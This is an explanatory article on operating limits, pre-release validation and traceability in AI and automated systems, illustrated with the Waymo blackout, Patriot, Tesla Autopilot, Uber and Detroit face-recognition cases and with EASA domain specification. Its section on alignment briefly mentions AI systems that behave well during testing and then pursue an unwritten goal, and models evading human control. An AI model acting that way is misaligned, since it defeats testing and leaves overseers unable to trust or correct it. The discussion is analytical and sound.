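# Operating limits, pre-release validation and traceability in complex AI systems

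## What operating limits, validation and traceability mean

Engineers use operating limits, pre-release validation and traceability to keep complex systems from doing harm. An operating limit is a stated condition within which a system should work, such as a type of road, a temperature range or a maximum running time. A system's limits together make up its operational domain. Validation before release checks that the system and its written requirements suit how people will actually use it. Traceability means keeping records that link each requirement to the design, data, software version and tests that address it, and that link an outcome back to its causes. These practices come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a malfunction can kill. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system, like an airliner or a reactor, can do damage even when every part works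 as intended.

On 20 December 2025, for example, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had planned for dark signals by having its cars treat them as four-way stops. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that replies usually come promptly. At about 5 p.m., however, requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals.

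According to the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two incidents, including the substation fire. The agency warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

Waymo reported no broken parts. Its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The rule's limit was therefore the number of requests that remote staff could answer at once. Waymo has not published that number, if anyone recorded it beforehand. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a note by the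 county transportation authority (SFCTA), records that at a city hearing the following March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

### The basic terms

The definitions below draw on *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper by Khlaaf for the security company Trail of Bits.

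| Term | Meaning | In the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to health, property or the environment | Any injury or loss that followed from the delayed ambulance and fire crews |
| Hazard | A condition of a system that can lead to harm | Driverless cars standing in lanes that emergency vehicles need |
| Risk | The likelihood of harm combined with its severity | How often cars block a lane, and how bad the delay can be |
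| Failure | A system stops performing a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits | None that Waymo reported: waiting was the specified behaviour |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its written requirements | Does the car stop, send the request and wait? |
| Validation | Checking that the requirements and the finished system are right for the real use | Is waiting still sensible when many cars wait at once? |
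| Assurance | The planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system within its stated scope | Evidence, in advance, that a fleet of this size can cope with an outage of this size |

Much of safety engineering depends on distinguishing hazards from failures. Khlaaf notes that engineers assess risk from hazards because it is often unclear how a single failure would lead to an accident. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers unreasonable risk that arises without any failure. As *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety vocabulary, summarises the standard, this risk can arise from performance limits or foreseeable misuse.

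Safety is a matter of degree. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates, which depends on how the system is used. For example, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial service and war.

Assurance comes from tests and standards, which give people good reason to believe something about a component without changing the component itself. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The rod is equally strong whether or not a safety standard for rods exists, but fitting it without one would be foolish. San Francisco's mayor asked for this kind of assurance in July 2026, after Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock, this time among the crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco reported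 in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) that the mayor wanted proof that autonomous vehicles can handle large-scale incidents.

### Harm as a property of the whole system

Several layers contributed to the blocked streets. The driving software recognised most dark signals, but when it was unsure, a further rule made the car send a request and wait for a reply. Waymo's staffing determined how quickly those replies came. City dispatchers trying to get cars moved made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and SFMTA says they spent most of that time on hold. Testing the model alone on pictures of dark traffic lights would not reveal any of these problems, however many pictures were used. A comment from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard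 to resolve if the design treats each car as independent.

Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and cannot be determined by examining each part separately. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that benchmark scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment describe a component, so good scores are necessary but do not establish that the system is safe. One of their cases is a model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Because US medicine spends less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

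In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model nobody can misuse is about as feasible as a computer nobody can misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. The reply is right about where to intervene, but whether a given model hurts anyone still depends on what people connect it to and who relies on it.

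### Random and systematic failure

Failures caused by hardware wearing out are called random failures. No one can predict when a particular valve will stick, but thousands of identical valves fail at a fairly steady rate, which engineers record as a mean time between failures. They can use such rates to decide whether to add a backup. If each of two independent pumps fails on one demand in a thousand, both fail together on about one demand in a million, so the second pump is worth its cost.

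A systematic failure comes from the design, the specification or the data, and it recurs whenever its trigger does. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Two copies of one program fail together when they meet the same trigger, so the second copy adds almost no protection. Something similar happened in the blackout, even though nothing had failed. Hundreds of cars followed the same rule, and a single event triggered it in many of them within the hour.

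Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for borrowing methods that assume random failure, chiefly failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a design can fail and what would follow. This method finds defects in components but misses problems that emerge from interactions between them. She also writes that the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, not what it will learn, so even a rigorous design process reveals little about how the model will behave. The data therefore has to serve as a specification, but the National Academies point out that it will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs.

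One example in Khlaaf's sample hazard table is a skin-cancer classifier trained on images in which some groups are missing or scarce. When it is used on a patient with non-white skin, it is more likely to classify a cancer as benign. Nothing has worn out, and failures per thousand hours would be a poor measure of the problem, because the errors depend on which patients are examined, not on how long the system has run. Khlaaf grades the hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence.

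Khlaaf calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures. That holds for wear rates, but error rates are still meaningful for learned software. Developers can count how often a model errs on a sample of cases, and the result depends on both the model and the sample. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. On a test set with 2% night images, its error rate is about 0.2%. If the same model is used where 40% of the images are taken at night, the rate rises to about 2.1%, ten times as high. The National Academies describe the same effect in medical imaging, when a system trained on a university hospital's patients moves to a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

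### How the three practices depend on one another

The classifier's two error rates show why a test needs an operating limit. The limit defines the population of cases testers should sample from, such as how much night-time operation, which hospitals, and how many cars in how large an outage. The test result holds within that limit, and applying it to other cases is a guess. Only a record can establish whether the system was within the limit on a given day.

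The record also has to identify the version tested, because the results may not apply to a later one. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and access to new tools, sometimes because an outside supplier has updated the model.

One missing limit in the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, weakened all three practices. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that the Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, run for only a few hours at each site, and shoot at aircraft. In the Gulf War of 1991, its batteries sat in fixed positions and ran for days, against much faster Scud missiles. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and converting that count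 for its tracking calculation lost a little precision. The error grew with running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.34 seconds after a hundred. This shifted the range gate, the area of sky in which the radar looks for the target next.

On 11 February the Patriot's project office received Israeli data showing that the system's range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The system loses its target at a shift of 50%. Since the shift is proportional to time, a simple calculation gives a limit of about 20 hours. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Army officials did not calculate the limit because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Four days later a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running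 for over 100 hours. Its range gate was off by 687 metres, and it never engaged the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software arrived the next day.

Without a stated running time, testers had no duration to test against, and the endurance test that GAO mentions came after the attack. Crews also could not tell when they had exceeded a limit. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach recorders, and the Army learned of the drift from their data. Records can therefore reveal a limit that nobody has written down, provided that someone turns the finding into a number and sends it to the system's operators.

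### Meeting the intent and being safe

Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goals and values that people want it to have. Khlaaf thinks this confuses safety with system requirements, which engineers keep separate. A system requirement turns what stakeholders want into functions. She regards those wants as human values, so she considers "value alignment" one type of requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others while it meets its requirements, or because of them.

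Khlaaf illustrates the difference between system and safety requirements with a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for a coming turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A developer can fully meet the system requirement without knowing whether the car meets the safety requirement. Khlaaf argues that treating the two as one has allowed AI companies to abdicate responsibility for safety.

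Alignment researchers have good grounds for rejecting this classification. Much of their concern is with systems that acquire a goal nobody wrote, behave well during testing and pursue the goal afterwards. In Khlaaf's own vocabulary, this is a hazard rather than a requirement, so work to remove it counts as safety work. Her remark that design determines how a model learns but not what it learns also supports their case, because developers who cannot control what a model learns cannot ensure that it meets a safety requirement either. Alignment researchers can also reply that human values include not hurting bystanders, so a properly aligned system would have no harmful intent to carry out. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and answers that well-meant specifications still produce harm that nobody foresaw, and the blackout supports her.

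Others draw the boundaries differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and they regret the growing tendency to treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the assessment of a system in its context of use and "upstream" for questions about a frontier model in general, such as whether it could evade human control. They look for ways each kind of work could inform the other. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) already applies a system-safety method to the upstream problem of losing control, by modelling an AI system as feedback loops that should hold it within constraints. Khlaaf seems right that proving a system does what its makers intended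 does not prove it is safe, but the argument against labelling alignment as safety seems weaker.

### Why aviation and nuclear power are the usual models

Accidents in aviation and nuclear power can be catastrophic, so governments license an aircraft design or a reactor before anyone may use it, and investigators trace the causes when something goes wrong. To get a license, builders must state limits and produce evidence early, and the prospect of an investigation gives them a reason to keep records. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, and Khlaaf points out that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle.

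Commercial jets have an impressive safety record. Their fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Neither aviation nor nuclear power is a flawless model, as the Boeing 737 MAX and Chernobyl show. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing, under business pressure, offered regulators a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

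## How undefined or unenforced limits lead to harm

Harm can occur when nobody defines a limit. Army officials, for example, never worked out how long a Patriot battery could safely run. Harm also occurs when designers know a limit but let users cross it, as with Tesla's Autopilot; when a limit is hidden in design choices, as with an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona; and when users ignore a written limit, as with a face-recognition search by Detroit police. In every case the organisation relied on a person to catch the system's mistakes.

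### Tesla Autopilot: a known limit left unenforced

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 (partial) automation, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Tesla designed Autopilot for limited-access highways, where vehicles enter and leave by ramps and there is no cross traffic. In road transport, engineers call a driving system's operational domain its operational design domain (ODD).

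On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot along US-27A, a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left in front of it. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that it did not identify this one.

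Tesla had placed both hard and soft constraints on Autopilot. The software applied the hard ones automatically. For instance, Autopilot would not start unless the driver wore a seat belt, and it kept to 45 mph where it could not detect the speed limit. The soft constraints were instructions on the screen and in the owner's manual, including the restriction to limited-access roads. The software looked up the type of road the car was on, but it used this information to cap the speed, not to decide whether Autopilot should run. Neither the two-lane road where the trip began nor US-27A had limited access, but the software allowed 5 mph over the speed limit on the first and would have allowed 90 mph on the second.

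Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and again the Tesla's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the driver switched on cruise control at 69 mph, 12.3 seconds before the impact, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. Within a five-mile stretch, 34 roads and driveways met the highway. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as designed for areas without cross traffic, but a driver could engage it on any road with adequate lane markings.

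After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that would confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It judged the other five companies' responses acceptable, but Tesla did not officially respond. In correspondence about a different crash, Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB also asked the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to check for these safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so, but would act if it found a trend of safety defects. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a check both contributed to the death at Delray Beach.

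An enforced limit would have kept Autosteer off both roads. It would not have made either truck driver give way, and both Tesla drivers could still have looked away while using ordinary cruise control, although they would have had to steer. A limit on road type also gives no protection on the roads Tesla designed Autosteer for. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot left its lane on a limited-access stretch of US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash barrier, killing the driver. The safety issues the NTSB identified included driver distraction and the monitoring of driver engagement.

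NHTSA had opened a defect investigation within two months of the Williston crash, and concluded that the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems had no defect. In August 2021 it opened another, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The summary that closed this later investigation, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were too thin. The other 467 fell into three groups:

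- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role. Tesla could have planned for this misuse because it followed regular patterns. The crash counts are not enough to determine whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they don't include the distance driven.

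### The recall and the courts

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost every one it had sold in the US with Autosteer. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and eventually suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, the roads it was meant for, but did not prevent them from doing so.

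About 99% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency opened a further investigation in April 2024 into whether the update works, after its preliminary tests of updated cars raised concerns and it learned of 20 more crashes of the same types. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

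NHTSA is also examining Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, where the limit at issue is visibility. In crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. This limit is harder to enforce than one on road type, because a car can look up the road type on a map but must detect poor visibility itself. Fatal crashes have continued. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three in which federal filings listed Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged, though that alone does not establish that the system caused them.

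A jury has considered whether a manufacturer should have enforced an operating limit. In April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

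Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The best public account of the argument on Tesla's side is the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry groups joined. The plaintiffs had argued that the car lacked geofencing that would have blocked Autopilot at that location, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and the brief argues that none of the three was customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that broader automatic braking would have made some cars brake for obstacles that weren't there, and that large verdicts will discourage makers from offering safety technology at all. Florida's attorney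 general has also filed in the appeal, with arguments that, according to Electrek, overlap with a failed state bill to limit makers' liability.

The argument from custom may prove stronger as law than it is as engineering. The NTSB wrote in 2017 that existing systems could assess a car's route and determine whether it fell within their operational design domain, and it noted that Cadillac's 2018 CT6 had a camera trained on the driver. The brief's argument about the cause of this crash is stronger. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's assistance, and the brief says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the result. Geofencing would have kept McGee from using Autopilot on that road. McGee might then have left the phone on the floor, but nobody can know. A limit on where Autopilot runs does not, however, stop a driver from fully pressing the accelerator.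 Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a later case in Texas in which a driver did so and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman.

### Uber in Tempe: a limit hidden in the design

Tesla stated its limit in the manual, but Uber's developers had built limits into their self-driving software that would have been hard for the people who worked with the car to find in any document. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe with an operator behind the wheel when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

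The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, which left plenty of time to stop. Federal investigators found three software features that kept the car from stopping in time.

Uber's designers did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the software had no basis for predicting that a person in the middle of the road would keep walking to the other side. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its classification changed several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle.

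Each change in classification caused a further problem because the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A few seconds of tracking would have shown Herzberg moving steadily towards the car's lane. Without that history, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, and often as a stationary one.

Uber's self-driving system recognised the emergency little more than a second before the impact. Because false alarms had made its cars brake hard for no reason, Uber had programmed a delay of about one second before any emergency response. The delay was supposed to give the system time to confirm the hazard, or the operator time to act. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in a second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its computer was driving. The warning to the operator sounded a fraction of a second before the impact.

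Each of these choices had a rationale, and a test of the sensors alone would have gone well, since they detected Herzberg. Together, the choices created an operating limit, because they made the car unfit for roads where people cross outside the crosswalks. If someone had written that limit down, Uber would have had difficulty justifying tests on city streets at all. A car cannot keep pedestrians to the crosswalks, so enforcing the limit would have meant changing the software or staying off such roads. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the delay.

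A written limit would not have stopped the operator from watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed.

### Face recognition in Detroit: a limit that users ignored

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Detroit police sent a blurred still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The accompanying form stated in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and did not identify anyone or justify an arrest.

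A detective then put the photograph into a set of six and showed them to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, picked Williams. The police used that identification to obtain a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He had not committed the theft, and prosecutors dropped the case.

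The witness's confirmation was nearly worthless, although on paper it meant the detective had gone beyond the lead. Face-recognition software searches a large collection of photographs for the face most like the one in the picture, so a wrong match is usually a good lookalike. Someone who then compares six photographs with the same video will tend to choose the lookalike too. The two identifications were not independent because both depended on the same resemblance.

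The problem recurred in February 2023, when Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face-recognition search had again produced a photograph, and a witness, this time the victim, had picked it from a set. The case was dismissed within weeks. Detroit already had a written policy at the time of the arrest that treated matches as leads.

In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and accepted tighter rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face-recognition result alone. Before putting a person identified this way in a photo line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Officers receive training on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department agreed to audit past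 cases in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

The rule on line-ups would very probably have spared Williams, because the police had no other evidence against him. But it binds only Detroit, does not make the software's matches more accurate, and leaves officers to judge what counts as independent evidence. Compared with the form's warning, the settlement changed the content of the limit less than it changed the consequences of breaking it, because a suspect's lawyer can now point to a court-backed rule.

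### Relying on a person as the limit

All three organisations could point to a person whose job was to intervene. Tesla maintains that "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" whenever Autosteer is on. Arizona prosecutors charged the test car's operator rather than Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Detroit's police chief at the time of the Williams case blamed the arrest on sloppy detective work.

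The NTSB included the Tesla driver's inattention in the probable cause of both Florida crashes. During the drive that ended in the Williston crash, the car displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and sounded six chimes. The driver responded each time and then let go again. Investigators calculated that the driver had roughly ten seconds to see the truck and react before the crash.

Designers have long known that people are poor at monitoring automation. The NTSB cites research going back to 1993 that finds this, and finds the same of any task that calls for passive vigilance. The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. Experience or a duty to watch does not seem to solve the problem. Uber's operator was paid to watch the road, and the Delray Beach driver knew the route from a daily commute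 and, according to his wife, was vigilant when using Autopilot.

Manufacturers can also worsen over-trust. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, while its checks on the driver were weak. The name may have contributed. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in marketing was misleading and broke state law. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then stopped using the term in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars there. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reports that the company has also dropped Autosteer from new cars.

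If a person is to serve as the limit, someone has to check that the person is paying attention. Tesla's method at the time of the Florida crashes was to sense small forces on the steering wheel. The NTSB considers this a poor substitute, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. The permitted gap between warnings was also long, though it shrank over the years:

| Software or rule | First warning after the hands leave the wheel |
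|---|---|
| Autopilot in the Williston car, 2016 | 1 to 5 minutes above 45 mph; below that, usually none |
| Autopilot after the update of September 2016 | 2 minutes above 45 mph, or 3 behind another vehicle |
| Autopilot in the Delray Beach car, 2019 | About 25 seconds at 69 mph |
| United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, expected in 2018 | 15 seconds, with the system switching off after a minute |

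Even the strictest of these would have come too late at Delray Beach, because the car had detected no hands on the wheel for only 7.7 seconds when it hit the truck. A camera that tracked the driver's eyes might have triggered a warning sooner. If Tesla had kept Autosteer off that highway, the driver would have been steering.

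## How an operating domain is specified

Engineers specify an operating domain by writing down the conditions they are designing for, precisely enough that other people can tell whether a given situation falls inside it. Tesla's restriction of Autosteer to limited-access highways was precise enough. Uber's unwritten limit, which ruled out roads where people cross outside crosswalks, would have been much harder to apply because it depends on what pedestrians do.

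A simple domain fits in a sentence. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, gives the example of a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image and allowed a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. For a system that moves through the open world the list is longer, and writing it takes five steps:

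1. List the parameters that could affect the system. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort them into environmental parameters such as wind, operational ones such as altitude, and system-health ones, such as whether the system must cope with a failed sensor.
2. Give each parameter a range or a set of allowed values.
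3. Record which ranges depend on others. A car's tightest possible turn, for example, depends on its speed.
4. State what the domain excludes, such as snow or darkness.
5. Work out from all this which data to collect and which tests to run.

Formally, a domain is a region in a space of parameters. With n parameters, every situation corresponds to a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the ranges together form an n-dimensional box. Dependencies and exclusions then cut pieces off the box. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the ends of the i-th range, and each gⱼ is a condition that is either true or false at a given point, the domain is

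D = { x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, and gⱼ(x) is true for every j }

An aircraft's flight envelope is a domain with two parameters, altitude and airspeed. Kaakai and colleagues draw one as an irregular hexagon rather than a rectangle because the speeds an aircraft can safely fly at depend on its altitude.

A full specification of an operating domain needs both the ranges of conditions it covers and their distribution, meaning how often each condition occurs. The image classifier described earlier made far more errors where night images were common, although day and night were both within its range. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore distinguishes inputs inside the domain from inputs that also follow the distribution the developers assumed.

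### Origins in road-vehicle standards

The term "operational design domain" comes from the car industry. SAE J3016 defines it, along with the levels of driving automation. The conditions in such a domain include the surroundings, the region, the time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. A later standard, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets requirements for how to write a domain definition. It arranges the attributes in a hierarchy and prescribes a format, but does not cover how to test the attributes or monitor them on the road.

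Even a well-written domain cannot list every situation a car will meet (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026), so testers have to pick cases that cover the essential ones. Many in the car industry do this with classification trees, which divide each input into classes and combine the classes into test cases. According to the same paper, trees are too simple for a domain as complex as road traffic, and a formal description of the objects in a scene, their properties and the relations between them is preferable.

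### EASA's two layers

Aviation adopted the idea and divided it into two concepts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, describes them in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* (2024) on machine learning. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, while the operational design domain (ODD) covers only the part that contains the model. Car engineers' "ODD" is therefore closer to EASA's "OD".

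EASA specifies the system-level layer because aircraft makers already record operating conditions, but less formally than a learned system requires. It adds a more detailed layer because the system-level description is too coarse for choosing training data. For example, a pilot needs to know whether the system works in haze, but the people who collect images also need to know how much contrast the camera delivers.

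The developer writes the OD first, as part of a description of how people will use the system. The OD must record correlated ranges, where the limits of one parameter depend on the value of another. The accompanying scenarios must include degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected. The developer then refines the OD into the ODD and links each ODD parameter to its OD counterpart. Some ODD parameters have no counterpart because they belong to the sensor, such as camera blur caused by vibration.

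An ODD range is often narrower than the OD range, to keep the model to conditions where it performs well enough. Occasionally it is wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model. Kaakai and colleagues give an example of a narrower ODD, for a component used during take-off. The component's OD runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, at up to 0.4 times the speed of sound. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at zero feet, and something else has to handle the few airports lower than that. The example also contains a mistake of a kind that tends to be discovered only in service. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the OD's speed limit during take-off, so the designers either meant to exclude them or left out a requirement.

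EASA says what these documents must contain but not how to write them. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) provide a table format modelled on ISO 34503. Each row names an attribute, gives its value and marks it as included or excluded. The rows are grouped under scenery, environment, and dynamic elements such as other aircraft. The ODD table has extra columns for the source of the data and its distribution. Any attribute without a row is assumed to be irrelevant, and someone then has to check that assumption.

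The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried the framework on PYCASX, research software that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. One of its models advises pilots to climb or descend. Some of the rows changed considerably between the two layers:

| OD for the whole system | ODD for the climb-or-descend model |
|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft: 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Difference in altitude: up to 10,000 feet either way |
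| Latitude and longitude: anywhere | No row, because position on the map does not affect the advice |
| Positioning by GPS | GPS error: none |
| A pilot, on board or remote | Pilot's reaction time: 0 seconds |

The range in the first row follows from others in the table. The model looks 60 seconds ahead, and each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet a minute, so together they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time. The last row is unrealistic because no pilot reacts instantly. Werner and colleagues took the figure from earlier research, but listing it in the table at least allows a reviewer to see it and object.

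In a self-assessment, the framework fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements considered and partly met the other three. Most of the table's distribution column is still empty because nobody has collected the necessary data. A more serious limitation is that the table cannot make one range depend on another, although EASA asks for this.

The researchers also compare their domain for the companion model, which advises on turns, with one that MLEAP, an EU research project, wrote for the same task. They count 16 attributes in theirs and six in MLEAP's. MLEAP's six do not include aircraft type, so its domain would include data from helicopters, which fly quite differently from aeroplanes. The longer list is better in this case, but a long list can still be incomplete.

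### A worked example: a camera-based landing aid

One use case in the *Concept Paper* is a landing aid by the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the ground, and a neural network finds the runway so the system can show the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The aid works by day, in clear weather and on hard-surfaced runways. EASA lists altitude, distance, time of day and weather among the parameters of the system's OD, and adds brightness and contrast for the ODD.

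A simplified version with five parameters shows the arithmetic. Each parameter has an invented range divided into six equal bins.

| Parameter | Range | Width of a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0 to 12 km | 2 km |
| Angle of descent | 2° to 5° | 0.5° |
| Sideways offset from the centre line | −3° to 3° | 1° |
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 0° to 60° | 10° |
| Visibility | 6 to 18 km | 2 km |

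The table omits altitude because it can be calculated from the first two rows, as the distance times the tangent of the angle of descent. An aircraft 4 km out on a 3° path is about 210 metres up. A separate row for altitude would mostly add combinations that cannot occur.

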